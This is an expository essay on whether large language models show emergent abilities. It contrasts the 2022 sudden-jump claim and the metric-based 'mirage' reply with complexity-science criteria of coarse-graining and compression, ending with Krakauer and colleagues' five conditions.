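# Emergence in language models as coarse-graining and compression: the complex-systems criterion

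## Language models and the claim that abilities appear suddenly

A system of many parts shows emergence when it has properties that its parts lack and that need their own description. A gas, for example, has pressure, but no single molecule does. Since 2022, researchers have also used the word for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly to mean abilities that appear once a model passes a certain size. They disagree about whether such abilities exist and whether they should be called emergent. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, propose reserving the word for cases in which a network also forms new, simplified internal variables that account for the ability. This proposal can be called the coarse-graining criterion.

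### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long calculation that uses two kinds of numbers. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, which then stay fixed. The network computes the activations anew for each input.

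The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The models discussed here are all transformers, in which every layer contains attention heads. These are small units that calculate which earlier tokens matter to the current one and bring over information from them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a family of eight transformers from OpenAI. The smallest has 125 million weights in 12 layers with 12 heads each. The largest has 175 billion weights in 96 layers with 96 heads each, and it represents each token with 12,288 numbers.

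Training runs the network over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over tokens. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Nothing in the procedure is specific to arithmetic or translation.

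"Scale" refers to the number of weights, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOPs) and the amount of text, which usually grow together. As they grow, the loss falls along a power law, so regularly that developers can forecast it before they train a model. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, noted that developers could not forecast individual skills in the same way. They compared the loss to seasons and individual skills to weather. The loss is an average over a wide variety of text, and any one skill affects only a small part of it, so a skill can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly.

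Researchers mostly test these skills through in-context learning. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem of the same kind. The model's weights don't change, so whatever it picks up from the examples exists only in its activations. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples and called the method few-shot, as opposed to zero-shot, where the prompt contains only an instruction. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), the largest GPT-3 model got 34.2% of three-digit additions right zero-shot and 80.4% few-shot.

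### The 2022 claim

Most later work uses the definition that Wei, Tay and colleagues gave in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), where an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a plot of score against scale, the curve stays near chance level for several orders of magnitude and then climbs. The paper has been influential well outside its field. *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers subjects from physics to sociology, reports that it has more than 5,500 citations.

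Three-digit addition is the usual example of an ability that appears suddenly. The model sees a few solved sums and then a new one, say 348 + 571, and its answer counts only if the whole number is right. Ganguli and colleagues report that every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion model got 8% and the 175-billion model got 80%. Later accounts usually shorten the first figure to "1% at 6 billion". Wei and colleagues place the emergence of this ability at 13 billion parameters, where accuracy first rises above its near-zero level, although a model of that size still gets most sums wrong. They place the emergence of four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion.

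The apparent jumps in ability mattered because reasonable guesses about what models could learn had failed. On a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance, so more scale had been enough.

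The threshold varies between models. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA, a Google model, at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability first appears is not a fixed property of the ability, and later models support this. In the tests in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Meta's LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 100% on simple addition. The definition is therefore relative to a family of models trained in a particular way. This makes it an odd fit for the analogy Wei and colleagues draw with a phase transition, since water's freezing point is fixed under given conditions.

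They also raised the soon-famous objection that a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer may hide steady improvement. They found that the loss on six of their emergent tasks improved even among small models that scored at chance. They did not think this settled the matter, because the smooth loss did not predict where the score would jump, and because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer has no intermediate steps to get partly right.

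### The reply from measurement

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made that objection quantitative. If the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, as $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ negative, then the probability $p$ of getting one token right is $\exp(-(N/c)^{\alpha})$, which rises gradually towards 1 as $N$ grows. Under exact-match scoring, an answer of $L$ tokens counts only if every token is right, so the score is about $p^{L}$ if errors are independent. A metric with partial credit, such as the expected number of wrong tokens, is about $L(1-p)$, which is linear in $p$.

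With one token per digit and a four-digit answer, the numbers look like this:

| Accuracy per digit | Exact match on four digits | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.4 |

Equal steps in the left column produce equal steps in the right column and increasingly large steps in the middle column. Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that the model had begun to understand addition at around 0.7.

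The formula can also estimate per-digit accuracy from the share of whole answers that are correct. If GPT-3's answers are treated as four digits long, a score of 8% corresponds to about 53% accuracy per digit and a score of 80% to about 95%, while the models that scored below 1% could have had up to 32% of their digits right. The leap then becomes a rise from 53% to 95% over a thirteenfold increase in size. These figures are only illustrative. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false. When adding, one missed carry can make several digits wrong, and many models handle two or three digits as a single token.

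Small test sets can also make an ability look absent, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore generated extra problems for two tasks, multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers, and found that all the GPT-3 models they tried performed above chance. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one would have to change to reach the right answer, the curves became smooth. But they had only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where most of the jump in addition happened, so the smooth curves are weak evidence about how performance changes in that range.

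Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had marked as emergent there appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Some of that concentration may reflect how often the benchmark uses those metrics. But when they took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared. This answers the point about classification tasks, because a multiple-choice question has no intermediate steps but its grade still jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable. They also created a seemingly sudden ability in image-compressing networks, whose reconstruction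 error fell smoothly with size, by counting only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

An early preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and says that language models may well have real ones. People who cite the paper as a refutation of emergence tend to be citing the preprint's conclusion.

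### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The fullest account of what followed is Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), whose current version includes work from 2026. They are not persuaded by the mirage argument. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, they argue, token edit distance counts this as one small error even though the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that one of the smooth curves looks smooth only because it is plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. The objection to edit distance seems fair for arithmetic skill. The objection to the axis is weaker, since Schaeffer and colleagues disputed that the rise in accuracy was abrupt and unforeseeable, not that it was large.

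Better evidence comes from jumps that persist when the metric changes. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then all three improved. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, instead of defining emergence by model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) contrasts this definition with the mirage view. One problem with the definition is that models with similar loss can differ in ability. Elhady and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments the survey describes,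 gave Meta's Llama 2 further training in Basque and other languages, with and without some English mixed in. The two versions predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by as much as seven points.

One example in the survey is weaker. Berti and colleagues count a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation as a jump under a continuous metric, but the metric is BLEU, which scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues had already shown that BLEU also has abrupt jumps.

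Two recent studies, which this report knows only through the survey, help explain why the evidence conflicts. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition tasks, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size. Researchers can afford to train only one large model per size, so whether they see a sudden jump or a gradual improvement may depend on luck. The team also partly reset two small Qwen models and trained them further from 80 different starting points, and the split persisted under a continuous loss score. Nobody has the budget to check whether full-size training runs behave the same way.

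Sun and Wang (2025) instead compared thousands of public models, 1,186 on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. But the models came from many families, and performance starts to rise at different sizes in different families, as it did in GPT-3 and LaMDA. Averaging many sharp jumps at different sizes produces a gradual rise. The finding is therefore good evidence against a universal threshold, but poor evidence against a jump within one family.

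Gu and colleagues (2025) found jumps in the loss itself, which makes them hard to attribute to scoring. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. The model learned the biographies only when they made up more than a critical proportion of the mixture. Below that proportion, it memorised almost none of them, even after thousands of repetitions of each fact.

Some jumps are products of the scoring and others are not, and readers can rarely tell which from a benchmark curve alone. As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

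### Three uses of one word

Researchers have also used "emergent" to mean things other than a sudden jump in ability, and Krakauer and colleagues collect some of these meanings from the literature. Evidence that an ability is emergent in one sense often doesn't show that it is emergent in another.

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. This definition concerns the shape of the curve of performance against scale, and the dispute over metrics is about emergence in this sense.

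Other researchers call an ability emergent when nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appears suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues cite such claims about numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. But next-token prediction doesn't target any particular skill, so nearly everything a model can do qualifies. Lu and colleagues (2023) concluded that the supposed new abilities were mostly in-context learning, which improves with model size. In their experiments, as Berti and colleagues describe them, four model families barely beat guessing on 20 of 22 tasks when the prompt contained no examples. Berti and colleagues doubt that the result carries over to newer models.

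Finally, some use the word for "world models", internal representations of the situation that a text describes, such as the position of the pieces in a game. Krakauer and colleagues list these among the abilities that models acquire without explicit training, but they are better treated separately, because a claim about a world model is about activations and no test score can establish it directly.

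On the other two uses, a model can qualify as emergent without anyone looking inside it. But networks that work very differently inside could produce the same addition scores. A network could reach 80% by memorising many sums, by estimating the size of the answer and correcting the last digit, or by adding column by column and carrying. The 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 8%, may have had a weaker version of the larger model's method or nothing like it. The curves therefore don't show what changed inside the network between the model that could not add and the model that could. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reads the mirage paper as a reason to track continuous quantities inside the network, and still finds discontinuities when it measures them.

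## Emergence in complexity science: coarse-grained variables that predict on their own

Complexity science, the study of systems made of many interacting parts, has a test for emergence that looks inside the system. The test is whether a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict what the system will do, without the small-scale detail.

A molecular simulation of air flowing through a pipe has to track the position and momentum of every molecule, and a litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ of them. Fluid dynamics instead uses the air's density, pressure and velocity at each point. An engineer who knows these can calculate how the air will move next, and knowing where every molecule is would not improve the forecast.

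Going from molecules to a fluid means treating all arrangements of molecules with the same density, pressure and velocity as a single state. A coarse-graining is a map like this one, which groups many detailed states into fewer, larger ones. It produces effective variables, such as pressure, that can be used to describe and predict the system. The equations of fluid dynamics are an effective theory because they contain only effective variables and still give correct predictions. The effective variables also screen off the molecules, meaning that once the variables are known, molecular detail adds nothing to the prediction. Krakauer and colleagues hold that any claim of emergence has to show at least a coarse-graining and a shorter description that still predicts, but they don't require an abrupt change.

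Effective theories work only within limits. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives the example of temperature, which is proportional to the average squared speed of a gas's particles. In a gas of $N$ particles, that average fluctuates randomly by about one part in $\sqrt{N}$. Temperature is sharply defined for a litre of gas, which has about $10^{22}$ particles, because the fluctuation is only one part in $10^{11}$. In a cluster of 100 particles the fluctuation is 10%, which makes temperature a poor description.

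### Four states and two numbers

A system small enough to write out in full shows what screening off requires. It has four states, a, b, c and d, and at each step it moves to another state or stays where it is, with these probabilities:

| From | To a | To b | To c | To d | To either a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
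| d | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each row must add up to 1, so twelve of the sixteen probabilities are free. Suppose we group a with b and c with d. The chance that the next state is in {a,b} is 0.8 from either a or b, and 0.3 from either c or d. These two numbers can replace the table if we only want to predict which group the system is in, and they work for any number of steps. For example, a system now in {a,b} will be there two steps later with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. They also give the long-run share of time $s$ that the system spends in {a,b}, since $s = 0.8s + 0.3(1-s)$, which makes $s = 0.6$.

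Once the group is known, the individual state adds nothing to predictions about groups, but it can still improve predictions about individual states. For example, a system in state a is twice as likely as one in state b to be in b at the next step, and the two-number description can't represent this difference.

A grouping of states predicts on its own exactly when the probability of the next group depends only on the current group. If $P(i,j)$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, this means that for any two groups $I$ and $J$, the sum $\sum_{j \in J} P(i,j)$ must be the same for every state $i$ in $I$.

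Changing one row is enough to break the condition. Suppose b moves to a with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, and to c and d with probability 0.3 each. The chance of staying in {a,b} is still 0.8 from a, but from b it is now 0.4. No single probability fits both, and the best compromise, 0.6, is off by 0.2 for each state.

The system's past now matters as well, because an observer who sees only the groups can improve the forecast by remembering the previous step. States c and d lead into the group {a,b} only through a, so a system that has just arrived must be in a and will stay in the group with probability 0.8. A system that was already in the group one step earlier is in a with probability 1/4 and in b with probability 3/4, so it stays with probability 0.5.

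Averaging can hide this failure. Over a long run, a system in {a,b} stays there at the next step about 62% of the time. Replacing 0.8 with 0.62 makes the two-number description give the correct long-run share, which is now 44%. But its predicted chance of staying is still wrong for every system currently in {a,b}, too low for new arrivals and too high for the rest.

### Refining a description until the past stops helping

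In physics, a macrostate is a large-scale state, such as a gas at a given temperature and pressure. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* defines macrostates through a procedure that starts from whatever an observer can measure. If past measurements improve the forecast, the current measurement leaves something out, and the observer splits the states further until the past stops helping. The observer also merges any states that lead to the same forecasts. The resulting states have the Markov property, meaning that the present state alone fixes the probabilities of what comes next.

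In the altered four-state system, this procedure gives three states: in {c,d}, newly arrived in {a,b}, and in {a,b} for at least two steps. The chances of being in {a,b} at the next step are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 respectively, and knowing the current state is enough to predict future groups as well as the whole record of past groups could. The same repair is familiar from mechanics, where a moving particle's position alone is not enough to predict where it will be next, but its position and velocity together are.

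Shalizi and Moore accept that people choose what to measure, but argue that the system's dynamics then determine which macrostates predict best. They were responding to the view that large-scale quantities such as entropy only measure an observer's ignorance. They point out that this view implies an ice cube melts because somebody knows too little about it.

Shalizi and Moore reserve "emergence" for coarse-grainings that also make prediction more efficient, meaning that a larger fraction of the information needed to specify the present state is informative about the future. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, whose only large-scale quantity still free to fluctuate is the internal energy. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of them are informative about the future when measurements are a millisecond apart, an efficiency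 of 0.87. Specifying every molecule takes $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits, and only half of that is informative even when the time step is a nanosecond. The two time steps are very different, but Shalizi and Moore calculate that equal ones would widen the gap. Coarse-graining does not always raise efficiency, and it usually destroys the Markov property, as it did in the altered table.

### The same condition for any changing system

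Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, state the condition for any system that changes over time. Let $a$ be a detailed state, $E_{\text{micro}}$ the rule that moves it one step forward, $\Phi$ the coarse-graining and $E_{\text{macro}}$ the rule for the coarse states. The large-scale theory emerges from the detailed one if

$$\Phi(E_{\text{micro}}(a)) = E_{\text{macro}}(\Phi(a)).$$

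One can simulate the molecules forward in time and then calculate the pressure, or calculate the pressure first and then run the fluid equations forward, and the answers must agree. Carroll and Parola allow the agreement to be approximate and to hold only under certain conditions, but they require the grouping $\Phi$ to stay the same over time. Otherwise, one could adjust it at every step to make any theory fit.

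Carroll and Parola wanted a definition of emergence that does not depend on surprise. Older accounts call a property emergent if nobody could have expected it or derived it from the parts, and the 2022 definition of emergent abilities also relies on failed prediction. Carroll and Parola object that what counts as unexpected depends on who is judging, and that a property that seems impossible to derive may just not have been derived yet.

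Carroll and Parola sort cases by how the large-scale theory is related to the detailed one. Often each large part consists of particular small parts and a simple formula connects them, as with the temperature at some point in a room and the molecules nearby. The connection can also be too complicated for any short formula, or it can involve small parts that are far apart. In all of these cases, a computer with the detailed theory and the map from small parts to large ones could in principle work out the large-scale behaviour. Philosophers call this weak emergence. Strong emergence would require the large-scale theory to contain something that the detailed theory lacks. Carroll and Parola point out that if consciousness were strongly emergent, the predictions of physics for the electrons in a brain would have to be wrong. Any emergence in language models is weak, because the weights and the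 input fix the probabilities that the network computes.

### What Anderson meant by "more is different"

The field's slogan, "More Is Different," is the title of a 1972 essay in *Science* by the physicist Philip Anderson. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to refer to the new coarse-grained variables and the rules that govern them, which let one leave out the microscopic detail, rather than to surprises that come from adding parts.

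Anderson's organising idea was broken symmetry, which Rizi illustrates with a fridge magnet. Each electron in the magnet has a spin, which acts like a tiny magnet, and the law that governs the spins treats opposite directions alike. Above roughly 450°C the spins are disordered and the material has no overall magnetism. Below that temperature they line up and magnetise the material in one direction, which cannot be predicted from the symmetric law alone. A single quantity, the magnetisation, summarises around $10^{23}$ spins and follows rules of its own.

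Anderson accepted that large things consist of small things obeying known laws. Rizi takes Anderson's lesson to be that reducing a phenomenon to basic laws doesn't mean one can rebuild it from them. For example, a complete theory of elementary particles would not explain a financial crash.

### Coarse-graining cellular automata

For most natural systems, nobody can check every possible grouping. In 2006, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched for groupings in elementary cellular automata, which are simple enough to allow it. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules.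 Under some rules the row soon settles down, and under others it looks random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general shortcut exists for predicting its individual cells far ahead.

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and looked for a way to turn each block into one coarser cell, so that the coarser cells obeyed a rule of their own. One step of the coarse rule had to match $N$ steps of the original, exactly and for every starting row. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, and they suspected that with more computing power they could have coarse-grained the other 16.

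Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. If we group its cells in threes and call a block black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink steadily from the edges. Rule 184 is a toy model of cars on a one-lane road, and grouping its cells in pairs gives a coarse rule with three states: empty road, flowing traffic and jam.

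The search also showed that coarse variables can screen off details that have large effects on the system, provided those effects never reach them. Some pairs of six-cell patterns in rule 146 lead to the same row after a few steps, so a coarse description can safely ignore the difference between them. But coarse-graining rule 146 to rule 128 also discards differences that spread through the original row without limit. Two rows that begin almost identically can become very different, while their blocks match at every coarse step.

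Other successes in the search are much less informative. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced rule 110 to rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step. They called a block black if it had a five-cell pattern that rule 110 can never produce, and white otherwise. That pattern can appear only in the starting row, so every block is white from the first coarse step onwards. The forecast is always right, but it gives almost no information about what rule 110 does.

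### Why correct prediction is not enough

The extreme case is a single group containing all the states. Every state leads to the group {a,b,c,d} with probability 1, so the grouping meets the formal condition but is uninformative. Shalizi and Moore mention it as an obvious failure, and Israeli and Goldenfeld excluded it from their search. Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that nearly every automaton has some exact coarse description if the blocks are large enough. If they are right, the existence of such a description is weak evidence that a system has interesting large-scale behaviour.

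Usefulness must therefore be a separate requirement. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, add it using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. They count a coarse-graining as emergence if it belongs to a class of maps the researcher allows, does more than rename the states, and improves some chosen property of the description. Shalizi and Moore's efficiency of prediction can serve as that property. It is undefined for the single-group description, because that description's state takes zero bits to specify and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

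Liu and Zhang show that reducing two networks by the same amount can have opposite effects on how well connected they are. They merged each of two 450-node networks into nine communities and compared three measures of connectivity before and after. In a network with dense communities and few links between them, all three measures rose, and the share of possible links that existed went from 0.02 to 0.75. In a network whose communities formed a ring, all three fell, and that share went from 0.32 to 0.25.

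They also cover approximate descriptions by letting the researcher set a tolerance for the largest mismatch between the two ways of making a forecast. The altered four-state system passes with a tolerance of 0.2 and fails with 0.1.

The drawback is that emergence becomes relative to a chosen property. Liu and Zhang admit that, without independent reasons for choosing that property, a researcher could favour a description and then find a measure on which it scores best. The danger seems smaller when the system has an output that people already want to predict, as a language model does.

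### McKenzie's definition: novelty alone

Some physicists define emergence without mentioning prediction. Ross McKenzie's review *Emergence* calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and the individual parts do not. *Types and Forms of Emergence* gives much the same definition and describes it as the common one in introductory textbooks. For example, gold is shiny although its individual atoms are not. Mass, volume and electric charge aren't emergent, because the value for the whole is the sum of the values for the parts.

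McKenzie discusses twelve other features that people associate with emergence, including unpredictability, self-organisation and sudden change. He treats them all as optional, because some may be neither necessary nor sufficient for novelty. When a liquid boils, for example, its density drops abruptly. But a liquid can also become a gas without a jump if its pressure and temperature change along a path that avoids the boiling line. McKenzie concludes that liquid and gas differ only in degree, so the abrupt drop brings no novelty. Conversely, glasses and some magnetic materials acquire new properties gradually as they cool. Krakauer and colleagues agree with McKenzie on this point, and neither would treat a jump in a test score as necessary or sufficient for emergence.

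The two definitions differ on other cases. The total mass of the gas in a sealed box is a coarse-grained variable that predicts its own future perfectly, but McKenzie excludes it because it is a sum. Conversely, a network that translates French has an ability that none of its weights has, so McKenzie's definition counts the ability as emergent however the network produces it. That definition is a reasonable way to mark out what complexity science studies, and it covers systems such as social groups, for which there is no prospect of an effective theory. But it does not distinguish a network that has memorised its answers from one that has formed a compact internal description of grammar.

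### Compressing states and compressing parameters

Grouping reduced the original system from four states to two, and from twelve free probabilities to two, so many different systems behave alike at the level of groups. Eight of the twelve probabilities can vary, changing how the system moves around within each group, while the 0.8 and the 0.3 stay the same. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) use "state-space compression" for the simpler description of one system's states, and "parameter-space compression" for cases where systems with different underlying settings arrive at the same large-scale result.

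Rajpal and Goodman wanted to know when each appears as a network learns. Their network had 500 units with fixed random connections, and the activity of the units at one step fed into the next. A trained layer condensed the 500 activations into ten numbers, from which a simple readout predicted the next input. The inputs were disguised versions of the paths of three chaotic systems, including the Lorenz system. They varied five settings, such as the strength of the inputs, to make 100 versions of the network, and trained each for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They repeated this with 20 combinations of random connections and data.

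They tracked both kinds of compression with information-theoretic measures, which quantify how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For parameters, they asked how much one could learn about a network's settings from how well its condensed activity matched the true state of the chaotic system. The score is 1 if one could learn nothing and 0 if one could learn as much as from the activity of the 500 units. It rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, reaching the halfway point by about epoch 8. For states, they measured how well the condensed activity predicted its own next value, beyond what the individual units could predict. This measure fell for about ten epochs, then climbed, reaching the halfway point by about epoch 40. Parameter-space compression therefore reached its halfway point about 32 epochs earlier.

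Part of the early change was unrelated to learning the task. Rajpal and Goodman also trained networks to predict scrambled targets, either with the time order shuffled or with the target taken from a different sequence. In these networks the parameter score still rose to about 0.85 and the state measure still dipped, but neither rose later as it did in the networks trained on unscrambled targets.

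The finding comes from a small recurrent network, not a language model, and only the layer that condenses its activity was trained. Training a transformer changes the weights in every layer, so the order could be different there. The settings varied by no more than 30% around values already tuned for the task, which may explain why the parameter score was so high before training began. The state measure stayed below zero throughout, and a value above zero would have been sufficient evidence of emergence by that measure, so the result depends on the direction of change.

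## The 2025 criterion for emergence in language models

Krakauer and colleagues carry this way of thinking over to language models. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who claims emergence must show a coarse-graining and a compressed description that still predicts the system.
2. A jump in a language model's score shows neither.
3. Researchers should therefore keep the word for cases where a model succeeds at a task and its network has formed new coarse-grained representations that are responsible for the success.

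They present a compressed description as a widely accepted requirement for emergence, though not a sufficient one. Anyone who defines emergence by novelty alone, as McKenzie does in *Emergence*, can reject that requirement.

The conclusion also requires more than the premises establish. A physicist can describe a gas by its pressure without the gas representing its own pressure. Similarly, a short description of a chatbot as a polite and well-read assistant can predict much of what it will write, but leaves open what happens among the activations. Krakauer and colleagues want the coarse variables to be inside the network because of how language models are trained. Training adjusts every weight individually to fit a huge body of text, so they class language models with organisms and economies, which take structure from a complex environment (knowledge-in emergence). Good behaviour in such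 a system could come from a vast number of separate adjustments with nothing simpler behind them, and behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

Some systems use their own coarse-grainings. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, proposed that the components of many adaptive systems jointly compute large-scale quantities and then adjust their behaviour to estimates of them. For example, traders produce a share price by buying and selling, and each trader then reacts to it. Gas molecules produce pressure but do not react to it in this way. The coarse-graining criterion is in effect a test of whether the components inside a language model use the large-scale quantities they produce, as traders do, or only produce them, as gas molecules do.

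### Why suddenness and surprise don't settle the matter

Emergence does not require a jump, since air has an effective theory even when nothing abrupt happens to it. A jump is not sufficient either. Krakauer and colleagues mention a program that works only once its final control loop is in place. Suppose a program adds numbers column by column but lacks the line of code that loops it on to the next column. Given 348 + 571, it adds 8 and 1, writes 9 and stops. It gets every three-digit sum wrong, and adding that one line takes its accuracy to 100%. The jump is large even with partial credit, since the program goes from one correct digit to all of them. But the programmer has only finished a design, and nothing in the program has reorganised itself.

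Surprise is also a poor test of emergence. Air pressure surprises nobody today, but it is still a standard example of an emergent property. Krakauer and colleagues also argue that claims of surprising abilities in language models rest on assumptions that nobody has conclusively verified: that the ability is new and general, that it does not come from memorised text or a shortcut, that simpler models lack it, and that the training data gave no reason to expect it.

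The last of these depends on how much of the world is already in language, and Krakauer and colleagues consider three possibilities. Language might be a nearly complete, compressed record of the world. It might mirror the form in which people think. Or it might work like a programming language, so that a model trained on enough text ends up with programs that nobody wrote on purpose. They have no definitive evidence for any of the three. The more of the world the training text contains, the less surprising a model's abilities are, and the weaker the claim that they are emergent. At the extreme, the network would match its data one for one, and would neither need nor form a coarse-grained model.

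### The five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence: scaling, criticality, compression, novel bases and generalization.

Scaling, as Krakauer and colleagues use the term, requires that a system develop a new internal organisation as it gains parts, and that this organisation allow a shorter description. Steady growth doesn't count. If a model's loss were proportional to $N^{-0.1}$, where $N$ is the model's size, every tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about 21%, whatever the starting size. They treat regularities of this kind as a baseline. Evidence of reorganisation would be a size beyond which the data need a different exponent.

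They reject one proposed break, double descent. As neural networks grow, their error on unseen data can fall, rise and then fall again. But fitting a straight line or a polynomial to data produces the same curve under the right conditions, so the curve is not evidence that anything special happened inside the network. They find work by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard, then still in preparation, more persuasive. In convolutional networks, a type common in image processing, the pattern of variation among the weights changed from an exponential distribution to a power law at the peak of the double-descent curve. This suggested that the network had begun to encode its inputs differently.

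Criticality requires a rapid or discontinuous change as some control variable moves, like the change in a magnet as it cools. Here too, the change must produce an organisation that allows a new description. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that plots of score against scale show this. Cooling a magnet changes one number, the temperature, but the single number on the horizontal axis of a scaling plot stands for billions of interdependent weights, a huge body of interdependent text, or both. Krakauer and colleagues do name a candidate, a 2023 study in which Angelica Chen and colleagues found a sudden drop in loss at the same time as a new internal structure for syntax, so the evidence comes from inside the network as well as from the loss curve.

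To meet the compression requirement, the model has to contain compressed representations and use them to become more accurate or more efficient. A zipped file is compressed, but a computer has to unpack it before using its contents. According to Krakauer and colleagues, the strongest evidence is a system that works directly on its coarse-grained variables, as they think happens in sensory perception.

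Novel bases are a form of compression. A basis is a small set of elements whose combinations can rebuild a much larger set of data. A computer screen, for instance, makes about 16.7 million colours by mixing red, green and blue light at 256 levels each. Krakauer and colleagues require the system to discover such an "alphabet" and use it to encode regularities. They also include manifolds, which are smooth, low-dimensional surfaces within a high-dimensional space. A network that placed its examples on such a surface could estimate what lies between them. They think little is known about whether language models contain such structures beyond simple cases.

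Generalization means that abilities acquired on one task help with different ones. In the brain, for example, groups of neurons that map physical space also process non-spatial information. Generalization is hard to establish in language models because outsiders usually don't know whether the training data contained a near copy of an apparently new problem. Krakauer and colleagues nevertheless see some evidence of it in work by Toni Liu and colleagues (2024), in which language models forecast later values in numerical records of changing systems without further training for the task.

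### "At least some" or "at minimum"

Krakauer and colleagues are unclear about how many of these conditions a case must meet. They introduce the list by writing that the word "emergence" typically applies when "at least some of the following conditions hold", and in their conclusions they reserve it for cases that meet "one or more" of them. But the conclusions also set a stricter rule, that emergence in language models "requires at minimum the identification of relevant coarse-grained variables". These variables must explain or predict the behaviour and screen off the weights and activations.

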